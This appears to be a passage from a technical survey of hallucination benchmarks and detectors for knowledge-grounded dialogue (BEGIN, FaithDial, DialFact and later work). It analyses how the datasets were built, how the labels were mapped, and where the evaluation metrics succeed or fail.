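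Dziri and colleagues built the last training set, BEGIN-Adversarial, themselves by generating unsupported replies automatically. They altered the evidence, for instance by substituting a verb or a named entity, and had a dialogue system write a reply from the altered text. The original evidence doesn't support that reply. If the altered sentence places Lake Baikal in northern Mongolia, the system will probably repeat the error, and the classifier has to learn to reject a fluent, relevant reply that is wrong in one place. This method takes little effort and produces difficult examples, but real systems also fail in ways that substitution doesn't imitate, such as inventing a personal history.

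### Copying and long evidence

The best classifier reached 45.9% macro F1 on BEGIN's test set. Labeling every reply "not attributable" scores about 27%, and the two classifiers trained on DNLI did no better, at 25.6% and 27.2%.

One reason is that the metrics partly measured copying. Dziri and colleagues found that unsupported replies that copied from the evidence scored higher than supported replies in the system's own words. Word overlap shows the problem most clearly. The evidence in the Baikal example is "Lake Baikal, in southern Siberia, is the deepest lake in the world". A reply that repeats this sentence with "coldest" in place of "deepest" is unsupported, but it shares 11 of its 12 words with the evidence, for an F1 of 0.92. The reply "No lake on Earth goes down further than this one" is fully supported but shares only the word "lake", for an F1 of 0.09.

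Dziri and colleagues found that none of the eight metrics could reliably tell supported paraphrases from unsupported replies, even though similarity metrics and classifiers should do better on the second reply. Copying looks like a good signal across a whole dataset because replies that recite the evidence are usually supported, so overlap and attribution rise together. But overlap is misleading when a system copies carelessly or paraphrases well.

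The metrics also did worse when the evidence was long. Evidence averages 271 words in TopicalChat and 27 in WoW. F1 does worse partly because it penalizes replies for leaving out evidence. A 15-word reply copied straight from 27 words of evidence can score up to 0.71, but the same reply copied from 271 words can score no more than 0.10, so any fixed threshold that suits one corpus will fail on the other.

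NLI classifiers and Q² don't have this arithmetic problem, but they have to find the relevant sentence in a longer text. The corpora also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. *TRUE* examines that effect more broadly by pooling its datasets and sorting the examples by length of evidence. Its three best metrics, Q² and two based on NLI, all performed moderately worse once the evidence passed 200 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Even on evidence of more than 500 tokens, Q² and the large NLI model kept an AUROC above 0.825.

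### Did the label mapping lower the scores?

Dziri and colleagues mapped both "neutral" and NEI, the equivalent label in Aug-WoW, to "generic". This also put the classifiers at a disadvantage, because one that correctly labelled an ordinary hallucination neutral received no credit.

This could lower the scores of even an NLI classifier that never makes a mistake. In BEGIN's proportions, 1,000 replies would include 235 attributable, 64 generic and 701 not attributable. If a fifth of the 701 contradicted the evidence and the rest merely went beyond it, the classifier would label all 235 attributable replies as entailment, for an F1 of 1. It would label 140 replies as contradiction, only a fifth of the unattributable ones, for an F1 of 0.33. It would label the other 625 as neutral, but only 64 of those would be generic, for an F1 of 0.19.

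The macro F1 of this flawless classifier is about 51%. If only a tenth of the unattributable replies contradict the evidence, it drops to 45%, slightly below the paper's best result of 46%. The true share is unknown because BEGIN gives contradictions the same label as other unattributable replies, but the 46% doesn't measure how well NLI models classify replies against the evidence.

Results with two labels support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues took 436 replies from BEGIN, half attributable and half not, and gave each model only the reply and its evidence. The *TRUE* classifier, the usual choice for AutoAIS, reached a macro F1 of 86.4% without further training. Always giving the same answer would score 33%. GPT-4 reached 77.5%. It accepted about four in ten of the unsupported replies, and these made up nearly all its errors.

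The mapping explains only part of the gap between 46% and 86%, because Li and colleagues also used a larger model and a balanced set. Their smallest classifier, RoBERTa, is a better comparison for the models in the original study. It has about 340 million parameters and was trained on MNLI. Even with two labels, it scored only 60.9% and rejected more than half of the supported replies, so the low scores in the original study are due partly to the mapping and partly to the classifiers' own limits.

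### Recent results

Few researchers have published new results on BEGIN in 2025 and 2026. Apart from the VISTA study, the main source is Kulkarni and colleagues, who left out the generic replies and tested each corpus separately. They scored GPT-4 by weighted F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. They scored metrics that return a continuous score by the area under the precision–recall curve. A random scorer would get a weighted F1 of 0.50 to 0.56 and an area of 0.50.

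| Metric | Measure | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat | WoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | Weighted F1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Q² with NLI | Precision–recall area | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore against the evidence | Precision–recall area | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| UniEval consistency | Precision–recall area | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 was the most dependable metric across BEGIN and the study's other benchmark, but a classifier trained on FaithDial's data beat it on two of the three BEGIN corpora. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

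BERTScore did worse than chance on the WoW replies in BEGIN, but on the benchmark's first release, which also consisted of replies from systems trained on WoW, it had the highest AUROC of any metric in *TRUE*, at 0.879. The two results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different measures and somewhat different versions of BERTScore.

The better scores on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat probably reflect the mix of labels rather than contradicting the finding about long evidence. Unsupported replies dominate in both corpora, and Kulkarni and colleagues call the apparent success a "mirage". They found that BERTScore and UniEval, a trained evaluator of generated text, classified every reply as a hallucination when their scores were converted to yes-or-no verdicts. On such skewed data, classifying every reply this way agrees with the human label most of the time, and also with the verdicts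 of better metrics.

They also found that a system can score well on some metrics by declining to answer, which BEGIN's generic label was meant to prevent. When they used the metrics to rate systems on other datasets, Google's early Gemma models scored well with GPT-4 and the FaithDial classifier but poorly with BERTScore. They read the replies and found that the scores differed because the Gemma models often declined to answer.

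## FaithDial: rewriting unsupported replies to fit the evidence

A good metric can flag unsupported replies, but a system trained on Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) will keep producing them because most of the human replies it learns from are unsupported. Dziri and colleagues built FaithDial to correct this training data, hiring crowd workers to rewrite WoW replies so that the evidence supported them.

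The workers first labelled the original replies and found that 71.4% contained hallucinations and 20.9% were faithful. Dziri and colleagues call this an audit of all of WoW, but the workers seem to have labelled only the dialogues they edited, about a quarter of the corpus.

For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri and colleagues had crowd workers label 4,000 WoW replies. The workers judged 74.4% at least partly unsupported, compared with 62% of the 200 replies labeled by the two linguists. Sampling error on the linguists' figure is only about seven percentage points either way, so the crowd workers were probably stricter.

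### The editing rules

Editing was faster than writing new dialogues, and it produced two versions of the same turn, which can help a model learn to tell faithful replies from unfaithful ones. WoW suited this approach because most of its unsupported replies also contained supported material worth keeping. Dziri and colleagues used only conversations that the apprentice, whom they call the seeker, had started and for which WoW recorded the wizard's evidence.

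The wizard is now a bot that may draw only on the evidence, and by FaithDial's formal definition its whole reply has to follow from that evidence. The seeker is still human and can say anything. What a worker did with each wizard reply depended on its label:

| Original reply | What the worker did |
|---|---|
| Partly or fully hallucinated | Replaced the unsupported content with content from the evidence, in new words |
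| Generic | Added content from the evidence |
| Uncooperative (faithful, but a poor fit for the conversation) | Made it fit the conversation and kept it faithful |
| Faithful and cooperative | Left it alone |

If the evidence didn't answer the seeker's question, the wizard had to admit not knowing and then offer some information from the evidence. If the seeker's next message no longer made sense after an edit, the worker rewrote that message too.

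In one conversation, the seeker wants to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The evidence defines surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a moving wave, which usually carries the surfer towards the shore. In the original reply, the wizard says it loves to surf and finds it exhilarating. In the edited reply, it says it can't surf because it is a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks, and then asks if the seeker knew that a surfer can ride either face of a wave towards the shore.

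The seeker's next message originally asked where the wizard likes to surf. That no longer made sense, so the worker changed it to ask whether there are waves outside the ocean. The evidence for the wizard's next turn was still that waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers. In the original reply, the wizard described a hidden cove nearby and said most such waves are in the Pacific, neither of which is in the evidence. In the edited reply, the wizard says that lakes and rivers have standing waves.

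The evidence answers the seeker's new question, presumably because the worker had read the evidence before writing the question. Real users don't know what a search engine will return, so edits like this make the conversation easier than a real one.

The edited replies also don't always meet the formal definition. The wizard may say that it is a bot, express sympathy and ask questions, as long as the evidence supports what it says about the topic. But a definition of surfing, for example, doesn't entail that the speaker is a bot. Dziri and colleagues also accept inferences that the definition excludes. In describing how workers paraphrased, they treat "She did not finish all of her work" as an inference from "She finished some of her work". Most readers would draw that conclusion, but it isn't a semantic consequence, since someone who finished all of her work also finished some of it.

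### Size and quality

FaithDial has 5,649 dialogues with 50,761 turns. Ten trained workers edited the dialogues, and a linguistics student checked samples of their work every day. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the seeker's messages. The share of wizard replies they edited is higher than the 79.1% that the audit did not classify as faithful, perhaps because earlier edits meant that some acceptable replies no longer fitted the conversation.

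Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies and, by majority vote, marked 94.4% as faithful and 5.6% as hallucinated. Other researchers have since found errors in FaithDial's labels.

Workers had to paraphrase the evidence, since copying it would have been the easiest way to make replies faithful, and an automatic check looked for copied segments. Dziri and colleagues compared FaithDial with WoW on coverage, the share of a reply's words that also occur in the evidence, and density, which rises with the length of the copied runs. If a 20-word reply shares ten words with the evidence, its coverage is 0.5 in any arrangement, but its density is 0.5 if those words are scattered and 5 if they form a single run. FaithDial's coverage is similar to WoW's but its density is lower, so its writers used the evidence's vocabulary without copying long stretches. For example, one evidence sentence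 defines homebrewing as brewing beer on a small scale for personal purposes, and the edited reply asks, "So you just brew enough for yourself?"

Replies in the edited dialogues often admit ignorance. A linguist read 45 of the dialogues and found that 48% contained questions the evidence couldn't answer. Half of the resulting fallback replies responded to objective questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to requests for opinions.

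### FaithCritic, a detector trained on the edits

Dziri and colleagues used the original and edited replies to train FaithCritic, a detector built as a RoBERTa classifier that receives a reply and its evidence. Its 14,000 negative examples are original WoW replies that workers had labelled as hallucinations. Its 20,000 positive examples are the edited replies and the originals that were already faithful. For comparison, they trained the same model on MNLI, DNLI and DECODE, a dataset of contradictions within conversations. The table gives each version's accuracy (%).

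| Training data | Tested on MNLI | Tested on BEGIN | Tested on FaithCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 62.5 | 58.8 | 38.5 |
| DNLI | 52.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |
| MNLI | 93.1 | 61.1 | 81.6 |
| FaithCritic | 74.7 | 71.6 | 86.5 |

On BEGIN, which none of the four had trained on, FaithCritic scored 71.6%, more than ten points above the MNLI version. But if the test set had the same mix of labels as the final BEGIN dataset, a program that called every reply unfaithful would do better, scoring about 75%.

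It is also unclear how much of what FaithCritic learned is about faithfulness. All its negative examples are original WoW replies, while ten editors following the same instructions wrote most of the positive ones. Those editors often had the wizard mention being a bot or open a fact with "did you know", so a classifier could learn to recognise their style and ignore the evidence.

A rough calculation suggests that a classifier could do very well by recognising only the editors' style. At the audit's rate, about 4,000 of the positive examples are originals and the other 16,000 are edited. Such a classifier would get those 16,000 and all 14,000 negatives right, for an accuracy of about 88%. FaithCritic scored 86.5% on its own test data, which neither proves nor rules out that it relies on style. Dziri and colleagues don't report training a classifier on the replies without the evidence, which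 would be the obvious check.

The BEGIN result is some evidence that the classifier trained on FaithDial does not rely purely on style, because BEGIN contains no edited replies. The classifier's success in Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison is also some evidence of this.

FaithCritic did much worse on answers to factual questions. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compares automatic scores with human judgements of 544 answers from four language models. FaithCritic's scores had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the human judgements, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4's scores and 0.50 for the share of an answer's words that occur in the passage. The study concludes that detectors trained on knowledge-grounded dialogue don't generalise well to this task. Q², also designed for dialogue, reached only 0.29, so the change of task probably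 explains part of FaithCritic's poor result.

### Training dialogue systems on FaithDial

Dziri and colleagues also trained dialogue systems on WoW and on FaithDial and compared their replies on FaithDial's test set. The systems date from 2022, so their scores no longer show what dialogue models can do, but the scores are still useful for comparing FaithCritic with human raters. Three raters judged each of 200 replies per system, using the two-stage AIS procedure.

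| System | Training data | Hallucinated, by FaithCritic (%) | Hallucinated, by human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | WoW | 46.5 | 55.8 |
| T5 with control tokens | WoW | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| T5 with loss truncation | WoW | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 4.3 | 23.2 |
| T5 with control tokens | FaithDial | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| T5 with loss truncation | FaithDial | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| T5 with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 1.4 | 19.9 |

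Loss truncation drops training examples that the model finds unusually hard to predict, on the theory that many of them are noise. InfoNCE is an extra training objective that makes use of the unfaithful replies as well as the faithful ones:

L = −log [ exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′) ]

Here c is a vector that represents the history and evidence, x⁺ represents the faithful reply, and the sum runs over the candidate replies, up to eight of which are unfaithful. The loss falls as the faithful reply matches the context better relative to the other candidates. Some of the unfaithful candidates are the original WoW hallucinations, and the rest come from a system that wrote replies from altered evidence, the method used for BEGIN-Adversarial.

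Training on FaithDial cut T5's hallucination rate by more than half in the human evaluation, although FaithDial is only about a third of the size of WoW. The replies' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4 also rose, from 2.97 to 3.63 for cooperativeness and from 1.72 to 2.33 for engagingness.

But FaithCritic greatly overestimates the improvement. For systems trained on WoW, its hallucination rates are within about ten points of the human ones. For T5 trained on FaithDial, its rate is 4.3%, compared with 23.2% in the human ratings. If the 200 rated replies are typical, FaithCritic must miss at least four-fifths of the hallucinations that people noticed.

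This may be because FaithCritic learned from the edits to treat the editors' style as faithful, while T5 learned from the same edits to write in that style. The remaining errors may also be subtler and harder for any detector to catch, such as a wrong detail in a reply that otherwise paraphrases the evidence. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a detector trained on the same data as the system greatly underestimates how often that system hallucinates.

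Q², which wasn't trained on FaithDial, also failed to track the human ratings, but it understated the improvement. Its NLI-based score for T5 rose only from 75.2 to 79.5. Dziri and colleagues suspect that Q² handles partial hallucinations poorly and so scored the WoW-trained system too high.

FaithCritic was also unreliable when Dziri and colleagues tested the FaithDial-trained T5 on other corpora. Compared with human raters, it underestimated the model's hallucination rate on CMU-DoG (21.8% against 48.4%) and overestimated it on TopicalChat (59.3% against 41.0%). Human raters still found fewer hallucinations from this model than from T5 trained on each corpus's own data, which hallucinated in about 70% of its replies. However, the FaithDial-trained model was less cooperative on both corpora.

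Three annotators also judged how systems handled 200 questions that the evidence couldn't answer. The FaithDial system trained with InfoNCE responded appropriately to 83.2% of them, compared with 33.3% for a WoW system trained with loss truncation. Much of the gap probably comes from the data, because FaithDial contains many examples of a wizard admitting ignorance, while WoW wizards often made something up. The difference in training method may also explain some of it.

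### HalluDial and HuDEx

Later researchers have used FaithDial's conversations to build larger datasets with replies from newer models. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) took the 18,357 wizard turns in FaithDial's training set and had five language models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5, write a new reply for each. GPT-4 labelled these 91,785 replies, marked where any hallucination occurred and gave a reason. It found hallucinations in 21,706 of them (about 24%).

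Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 write two deliberately hallucinated replies for each turn, one that conflicted with established facts and one that was unfaithful to the evidence. HalluDial also includes FaithDial's own replies as faithful examples, for a total of 146,856 samples. Human editors could not easily produce nearly that many, but the labels on the models' natural replies are GPT-4's judgments.

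HalluJudge, the detector that Luo and colleagues trained on HalluDial, reached 86.5% accuracy on HalluDial's test set and beat every version of GPT-4 they tried. The version that had produced the labels scored 79.5%. When it labelled the data, it had FaithDial's edited reply for comparison, which may account for some of the difference. For the natural replies, HalluJudge's score measures how well it predicts GPT-4's labels, which may be wrong.

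In *HUDEX*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, HuDEx, directly on FaithDial and two other datasets to detect hallucinations and explain them. They separated the original and edited versions of each reply, dropped generic and uncooperative replies, and had Llama 3 70B write an explanation for each label.

On FaithDial's test set, HuDEx was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o (about chance) and 47.9% for Llama 3 70B. These scores are suspiciously low, since the older MNLI classifier scored 81.6% on a very similar task and HuDEx itself reached 80.6% on another set of dialogues.

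One possible cause is a mismatch between labels and replies. FaithDial's labels describe the original WoW replies, so if an edited reply kept its original label, a detector that correctly judged it faithful would be marked wrong. Whatever the cause, the HuDEx figures are weak evidence that FaithDial is hard for modern models.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use FaithDial to test new ways of generating text. They also use it to test judges. For example, Lewis and colleagues used 2,229 of its annotated replies in the VISTA study.

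*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) compares ways of choosing each next word in a reply. The method it proposes, CoDe, computes the model's word probabilities with and without the evidence and blends the two. It gives more weight to the probabilities computed with the evidence when the two sets disagree or when the model has low confidence without the evidence. CoDe aims to produce replies that keep to the evidence without reciting it.

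They scored the same replies with FaithCritic and with a version of HalluJudge they had retrained because its developers hadn't released the original. The FaithCritic score is the average predicted probability that a reply is faithful, and the HalluJudge score is the share of replies it classifies as faithful.

| Model, with ordinary decoding | FaithCritic | HalluJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 | 86.9 |
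| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6 | 92.2 |

The two measures differ slightly, but that can hardly explain a gap of 45 to 68 points. The models appear rarely faithful in the first column and nearly always faithful in the second. The detectors also rank Llama 2 and Mistral in opposite orders.

FaithCritic may score these models too low because they don't write like FaithDial's editors, though HalluJudge could also be too lenient. The detectors agree much more closely when only the decoding method changes. For Llama 2, both give CoDe the highest score and random sampling from the 50 most likely words the lowest. FaithCritic therefore seems more useful for comparing versions of one model than for estimating how often a model hallucinates.

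Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, used FaithDial to test Dream, a language model that refines a whole reply over several passes instead of writing it word by word. They edited Dream's weights to dampen patterns of internal activity associated with hallucination. The edit cut the hallucination rate from 92% to 74% as measured by FaithCritic, and from 93% to 50% as judged by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the full test set, they report FaithCritic rates of 85.9% before the edit and 75.4% after it.

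The judge's instructions differ from FaithDial's definition in two ways. They allow a reply to draw on the history as well as the evidence, so a wizard that repeats something the seeker said earlier can pass. They also count broken or repetitive text as a hallucination, so some of the 43-point drop may reflect more fluent writing.

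## DialFact: fact-checking replies against Wikipedia

Gupta and colleagues built DialFact to test the whole process of fact-checking, which usually starts with only a statement and requires a search for evidence, in this case in Wikipedia. FaithDial's editors, by contrast, were given a single evidence sentence with each turn. DialFact's labels also separate refuted replies from those with not enough information (NEI), a distinction similar to one that Dziri and colleagues gave up on when they piloted BEGIN. DialFact has 22,245 labelled replies, which Gupta and colleagues call claims even when a reply makes several statements.

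### From a reply to a verdict

In the paper's main example, one speaker has family in Ireland and asks whether the other has ever been there. The evidence is that Ireland is an island in the North Atlantic. Here are four possible replies, slightly reworded:

| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| I haven't been, but I'd like to. | Not verifiable |
| I haven't. It's an island in the North Atlantic, right? | Supported |
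| I haven't. Isn't it somewhere in the North Pacific? | Refuted |
| I haven't. I heard no place in Europe gets more tourists. | NEI |

A system has to get to these labels in three steps, and DialFact scores each step separately:

1. The system decides whether the reply contains at least one fact that Wikipedia could confirm or deny. The first reply doesn't, because it only expresses a wish.
2. It searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and picks out the most useful sentences.
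3. It compares the reply with those sentences and returns supported, refuted or NEI. Replies with nothing to check count as NEI.

The second and third replies phrase their facts as questions. Under the AIS definition, a question can never be attributable, but DialFact's annotators judge the fact it contains.

One wrong detail is enough for a claim to count as refuted. In an example from the annotators' instructions, a reply correctly names two of the three waterfalls that make up Niagara Falls but calls the third "Sommer Falls" instead of Bridal Veil Falls, so the whole reply is refuted.

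### Making claims that are hard to check

Gupta and colleagues took conversations from the validation and test portions of Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) and added new replies to them. Programs produced about half of these replies, in four ways:

- Negation: 42 rules insert words such as "not" into a reply's verb phrases.
- Substitution: a program swaps a named entity for another of the same type, or an adjective for its opposite ("best" becomes "worst").
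- Mask-and-fill: one model hides the words that matter most to whether the claim is supported. A second model fills the gaps using no evidence, a randomly chosen sentence from the background articles, or a sentence about a similar entity.
- Generation from wrong evidence: a chatbot called Blenderbot writes a new reply from the same kinds of unsuitable evidence, with settings that encourage surprising words.

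Some of the results are bizarre. In a conversation about cod, one generated claim describes the fish as a large fruit with fleshy petals.

To find difficult claims, Gupta and colleagues ran four existing classifiers on the candidates and measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each label. A classifier that gives three labels a third each has an entropy of 1.10 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives them 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.39. For each conversation, they kept the four claims with the highest total entropy. This procedure finds subtly wrong claims, but it probably also favours badly written or ambiguous ones.

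Three crowd workers then labelled each generated claim, and the majority label became final. They chose evidence for each claim from a list of candidate sentences and could search Wikipedia for more. The first worker could also repair a claim or reject it as incoherent, and 5% of claims were rejected.

Crowd workers wrote the other half of the claims. Each received a conversation, evidence and a label, and wrote a reply to fit that label. For refuted claims, workers were told to avoid "not" and similar words, because a classifier could learn to treat negation as a sign of falsehood. Other workers then labelled these claims without relying on the preset label. Gupta and colleagues dropped about 7% of the claims because two further labels both differed from the intended one.

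| | Supported | Refuted | NEI, factual | NEI, nothing to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,132 | 2,242 | 1,428 | 3,050 | 10,852 |
| Human-written | 3,149 | 5,056 | 3,104 | 84 | 11,393 |
| All | 7,281 | 7,298 | 4,532 | 3,134 | 22,245 |

The programs were mostly designed to produce false or uncheckable claims, yet workers labelled nearly twice as many generated claims supported as refuted. Labels based only on the method of generation would have been wrong very often.

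### Where the annotators disagreed

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for the labels of human-written claims, 0.58 for those of generated claims, and only 0.49 for whether a claim contained anything to check. Gupta and colleagues give the example "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", which could be an opinion or a factual claim about the band's standing. Such disagreements rarely affect the final verdict, because workers usually chose NEI for these claims either way.

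Confusion between refuted and NEI (not enough information) matters more. An NEI label depends partly on how well the worker searched, since one who misses the sentence that disproves a claim will label the claim NEI. If a better search program later finds that sentence and the system correctly answers "refuted", DialFact will count that answer as wrong.

The boundary between refuted and NEI can be unclear even when evidence is available. One claim is that Japanese originated in prehistoric times, when many cultures spoke to one another. The evidence is that little is known of the language's prehistory. Annotators labelled the claim refuted, and Gupta and colleagues cite it as an example of models failing at reasoning that people can do. But four of their six models answered NEI, which is defensible because a lack of knowledge about a period doesn't disprove a statement about it.

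### Aug-WoW and the first results

DialFact has no training portion, because Gupta and colleagues didn't want models to learn the quirks of the dataset. They trained their own model, Aug-WoW, on synthetic claims made from WoW's training conversations. It started from a classifier trained on colloquial claims and then learned from three further groups of examples:

- 46,934 supported claims, which are original WoW replies paired with their evidence, after a filter based on shared words
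- 38,895 refuted claims, made by negation and substitution
- 40,000 NEI claims, made by pairing claims with unrelated evidence or generating them from random evidence

Many "supported" examples were probably mislabelled, because a filter that counts shared words can't remove WoW replies that mix supported and unsupported material. This may also help explain why a classifier trained on Aug-WoW data did poorly on BEGIN.

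The table gives each model's accuracy (%) on the test set. Annotators chose the "gold" evidence, and a search program found the "retrieved" evidence.

| Model | Main training data | Gold | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | Contradictions within conversations | 37.8 | 35.3 |
| DNLI | Sentence pairs from conversations between assigned characters | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| VitaminC | Claims with near-identical evidence that leads to opposite verdicts | 57.6 | 46.2 |
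| CorefBERT | Colloquial claims, with a model designed to link pronouns to names | 61.4 | 47.6 |
| Colloquial | Formal claims rewritten in a casual style | 63.5 | 48.1 |
| Aug-WoW | Colloquial claims plus synthetic WoW claims | 69.2 | 51.6 |
| Aug-WoW, larger version | The same | 70.9 | 45.8 |

These systems date from 2021 and later ones have overtaken them, but their scores still help show where the task is difficult. Aug-WoW loses nearly 18 points when it works from retrieved evidence, and the larger version loses 25, which suggests that irrelevant sentences misled the larger version more easily. Part of the loss is unavoidable. If the search returns nothing relevant to a true claim, a careful checker should answer NEI, but DialFact's label is still "supported".

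The entropy selection disadvantaged some baselines, because Gupta and colleagues kept the generated claims for which classifiers trained on the DECODE, DNLI, VitaminC and colloquial data gave uncertain predictions. The selection doesn't explain Aug-WoW's lead, though, because the lead was larger on human-written claims, which had not gone through it (74.2% against 66.4% for the next best model), than on generated ones (63.9% against 61.3%).

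The best method for the first step, spotting claims that can be checked, was right 82.8% of the time. About 88% of the test claims are checkable, so a program that labeled every claim checkable would have been right more often.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a version of Aug-WoW using only the claims, to test whether wording alone reveals the label. It scored 33.2%, about the same as always choosing one label, because the test set is split almost evenly between the three. But the model was trained on synthetic claims, so it could not have learned patterns specific to DialFact's human writers. One such pattern is that about 95% of the human-written claims containing "only one" are refuted, perhaps because writers who had to avoid "not" looked for another way to make a sentence false. A model trained directly on DialFact could exploit this.

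### The biathlon error

One conversation shows how word overlap misleads a checker. A speaker asks which two sports make up the biathlon and is told that it combines them into one event called the cross-country ski race. The evidence describes the biathlon as a winter sport that combines cross-country skiing and rifle shooting.

Nearly every important word in the reply has a match in the evidence: "biathlon", "combine", "sports", "cross country", "ski". But the evidence describes cross-country skiing as one of the two parts, while the reply uses it as the name of the whole. To reject the claim, a checker has to detect this difference and the omission of rifle shooting. DNLI, CorefBERT and the Colloquial model predicted "supported", and VitaminC predicted NEI. Aug-WoW and DECODE correctly predicted "refuted", although DECODE's overall accuracy of 37.8% suggests some luck.

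Aug-WoW made the opposite mistake on a claim about the musician Dave Grohl. The claim states that Grohl was in the group Them Crooked Vultures, which the evidence confirms, and adds that it was "not one of his best groups". Annotators ignored the opinion and labelled the claim supported. Aug-WoW and three other models labelled it refuted, probably because of the word "not".

### Why the history helps the search but not the verdict

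In another conversation about Elvis Presley, one speaker asks when he died, and the reply is that some think he died on August 16, 1977. A search program given only this reply has a date and a pronoun but not Presley's name, which is in an earlier turn.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added the last two turns to the search query. The program then found an article containing the gold evidence for 75.0% of claims, up from 60.8%. At the next stage, in which a model ranks individual sentences, history raised the share of gold evidence among the top five from 70.1% to 75.4%.

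The history made little difference to the verdict. With gold evidence, Aug-WoW scored 68.1% without the history and 69.2% with it. The gold evidence already gives Elvis's full name and both of his dates, so the checker only has to compare one date with another. "He" is usually the person in the evidence, because annotators used the history when they chose that evidence. Retrieved evidence may be about the wrong person, which the history could in principle reveal, but Aug-WoW didn't benefit there either, scoring 52.4% without the history and 51.6% with it.

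Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, looked for a better way to use the history in searches. One of their examples is a claim about the year in which "Paul" was born, in a conversation about Paul McCartney. A search for the claim alone also turns up Pope Paul I. Joining the claim and the history into one query brings in the right name, but it also brings in other topics from the conversation. They instead ran separate searches:

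documents = top k for the claim ∪ top 1 for each earlier turn

With k = 10, this method found the right article for 81.9% of claims, compared with 76.5% for a joined query using the same search tool. The best complete system reached 63.6% accuracy with retrieved evidence, twelve points above Aug-WoW. Most of the gain came from a better verdict model, since giving Aug-WoW the new evidence raised its score by less than three points, to 54.4%.

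That best system had trained on DialFact data, which Gupta and colleagues had wanted to avoid. The training also made it worse at ordinary fact-checking. Its accuracy on FEVER, a dataset of standalone claims about Wikipedia topics, was 64.9%, compared with 79.8% for a model trained only on FEVER. Chamoun and colleagues got most of the benefit without dialogue training by checking only the part of each reply that best matched the evidence. This version scored 60.7% on DialFact and 77.0% on FEVER. But it can miss errors elsewhere in the reply, and under DialFact's rules any such error should make the whole claim refuted.

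The newer benchmark *TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right article. It contains nearly 12,000 podcast-style conversations, generated from news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh and paired with audio. Systems follow the same three steps as in DialFact but search only the article behind the conversation. On the English conversations, a verdict model reached a macro F1 of 89.3% with gold evidence and 89.2% with retrieved evidence, a gap of 0.1 points compared with nearly 18 for Aug-WoW.

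In TRILOGUE, conversation history did help the verdict when the model received no evidence. Its F1 for false English claims rose from 72.3% with the claim alone to 80.3% with the full conversation. Chun and colleagues suggest that other speakers' challenges and corrections help. A challenge is a useful clue when there is no evidence, but it doesn't establish that the claim is false.

### Rewriting claims before checking them

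A system can rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone, instead of giving the history to the search program. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, found that 42.1% of DialFact's claims contain at least one pronoun, so many could benefit from rewriting. They illustrate the problem with an invented, unpunctuated reply about Apollo 11, in which "it" refers to the mission in one clause and the television broadcast in another.

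Their system first restores apostrophes and expands contractions, then adds punctuation and capital letters. It then replaces pronouns with names or phrases from earlier in the conversation. A program proposes up to ten candidates for each pronoun, and a language model picks one. For example, "He was born in Tupelo Mississippi" becomes "Elvis was born in Tupelo Mississippi".

A wrong choice would change what the claim means, so a gate decides whether to keep the rewrite. It calculates

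s = 0.4e + 0.2m + 0.4(1 − c)

where m is the similarity in meaning between the original claim and the rewrite. An NLI model supplies e and c by comparing the rewrite with the history plus the original claim, in both directions. The lower of the two entailment probabilities is e, and the higher of the two contradiction probabilities is c. For verdicts, the system keeps the rewrite if s is at least 0.70 and otherwise goes back to the original. The Elvis rewrite scored 0.79.

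One of the two entailment tests, read strictly, is nearly impossible to pass, because a single rewritten claim can't entail everything said earlier in the conversation. The filter still accepted 46.6% of the rewrites, so it seems to depend on the NLI model predicting entailment where it doesn't strictly hold.

| Version of the claim | Recall of the top search result (%) | Accuracy with gold evidence (%) | Accuracy with retrieved evidence (%) |
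|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 62.7 | 34.9 |
| Apostrophes, punctuation and capitals fixed | 53.2 | 62.8 | 35.0 |
| Pronouns also replaced | 55.5 | 63.2 | 34.1 |
| Pronouns also replaced, with gate | 55.6 | 63.8 | 35.5 |

Tidying the text made almost no difference. Replacing pronouns improved the search by two points, but without the gate it slightly lowered the accuracy of the full process. When Park and Zubiaga had a language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, do all the rewriting in one step, accuracy with gold evidence fell to 58.3%, and the gate rejected about 99% of the rewrites.

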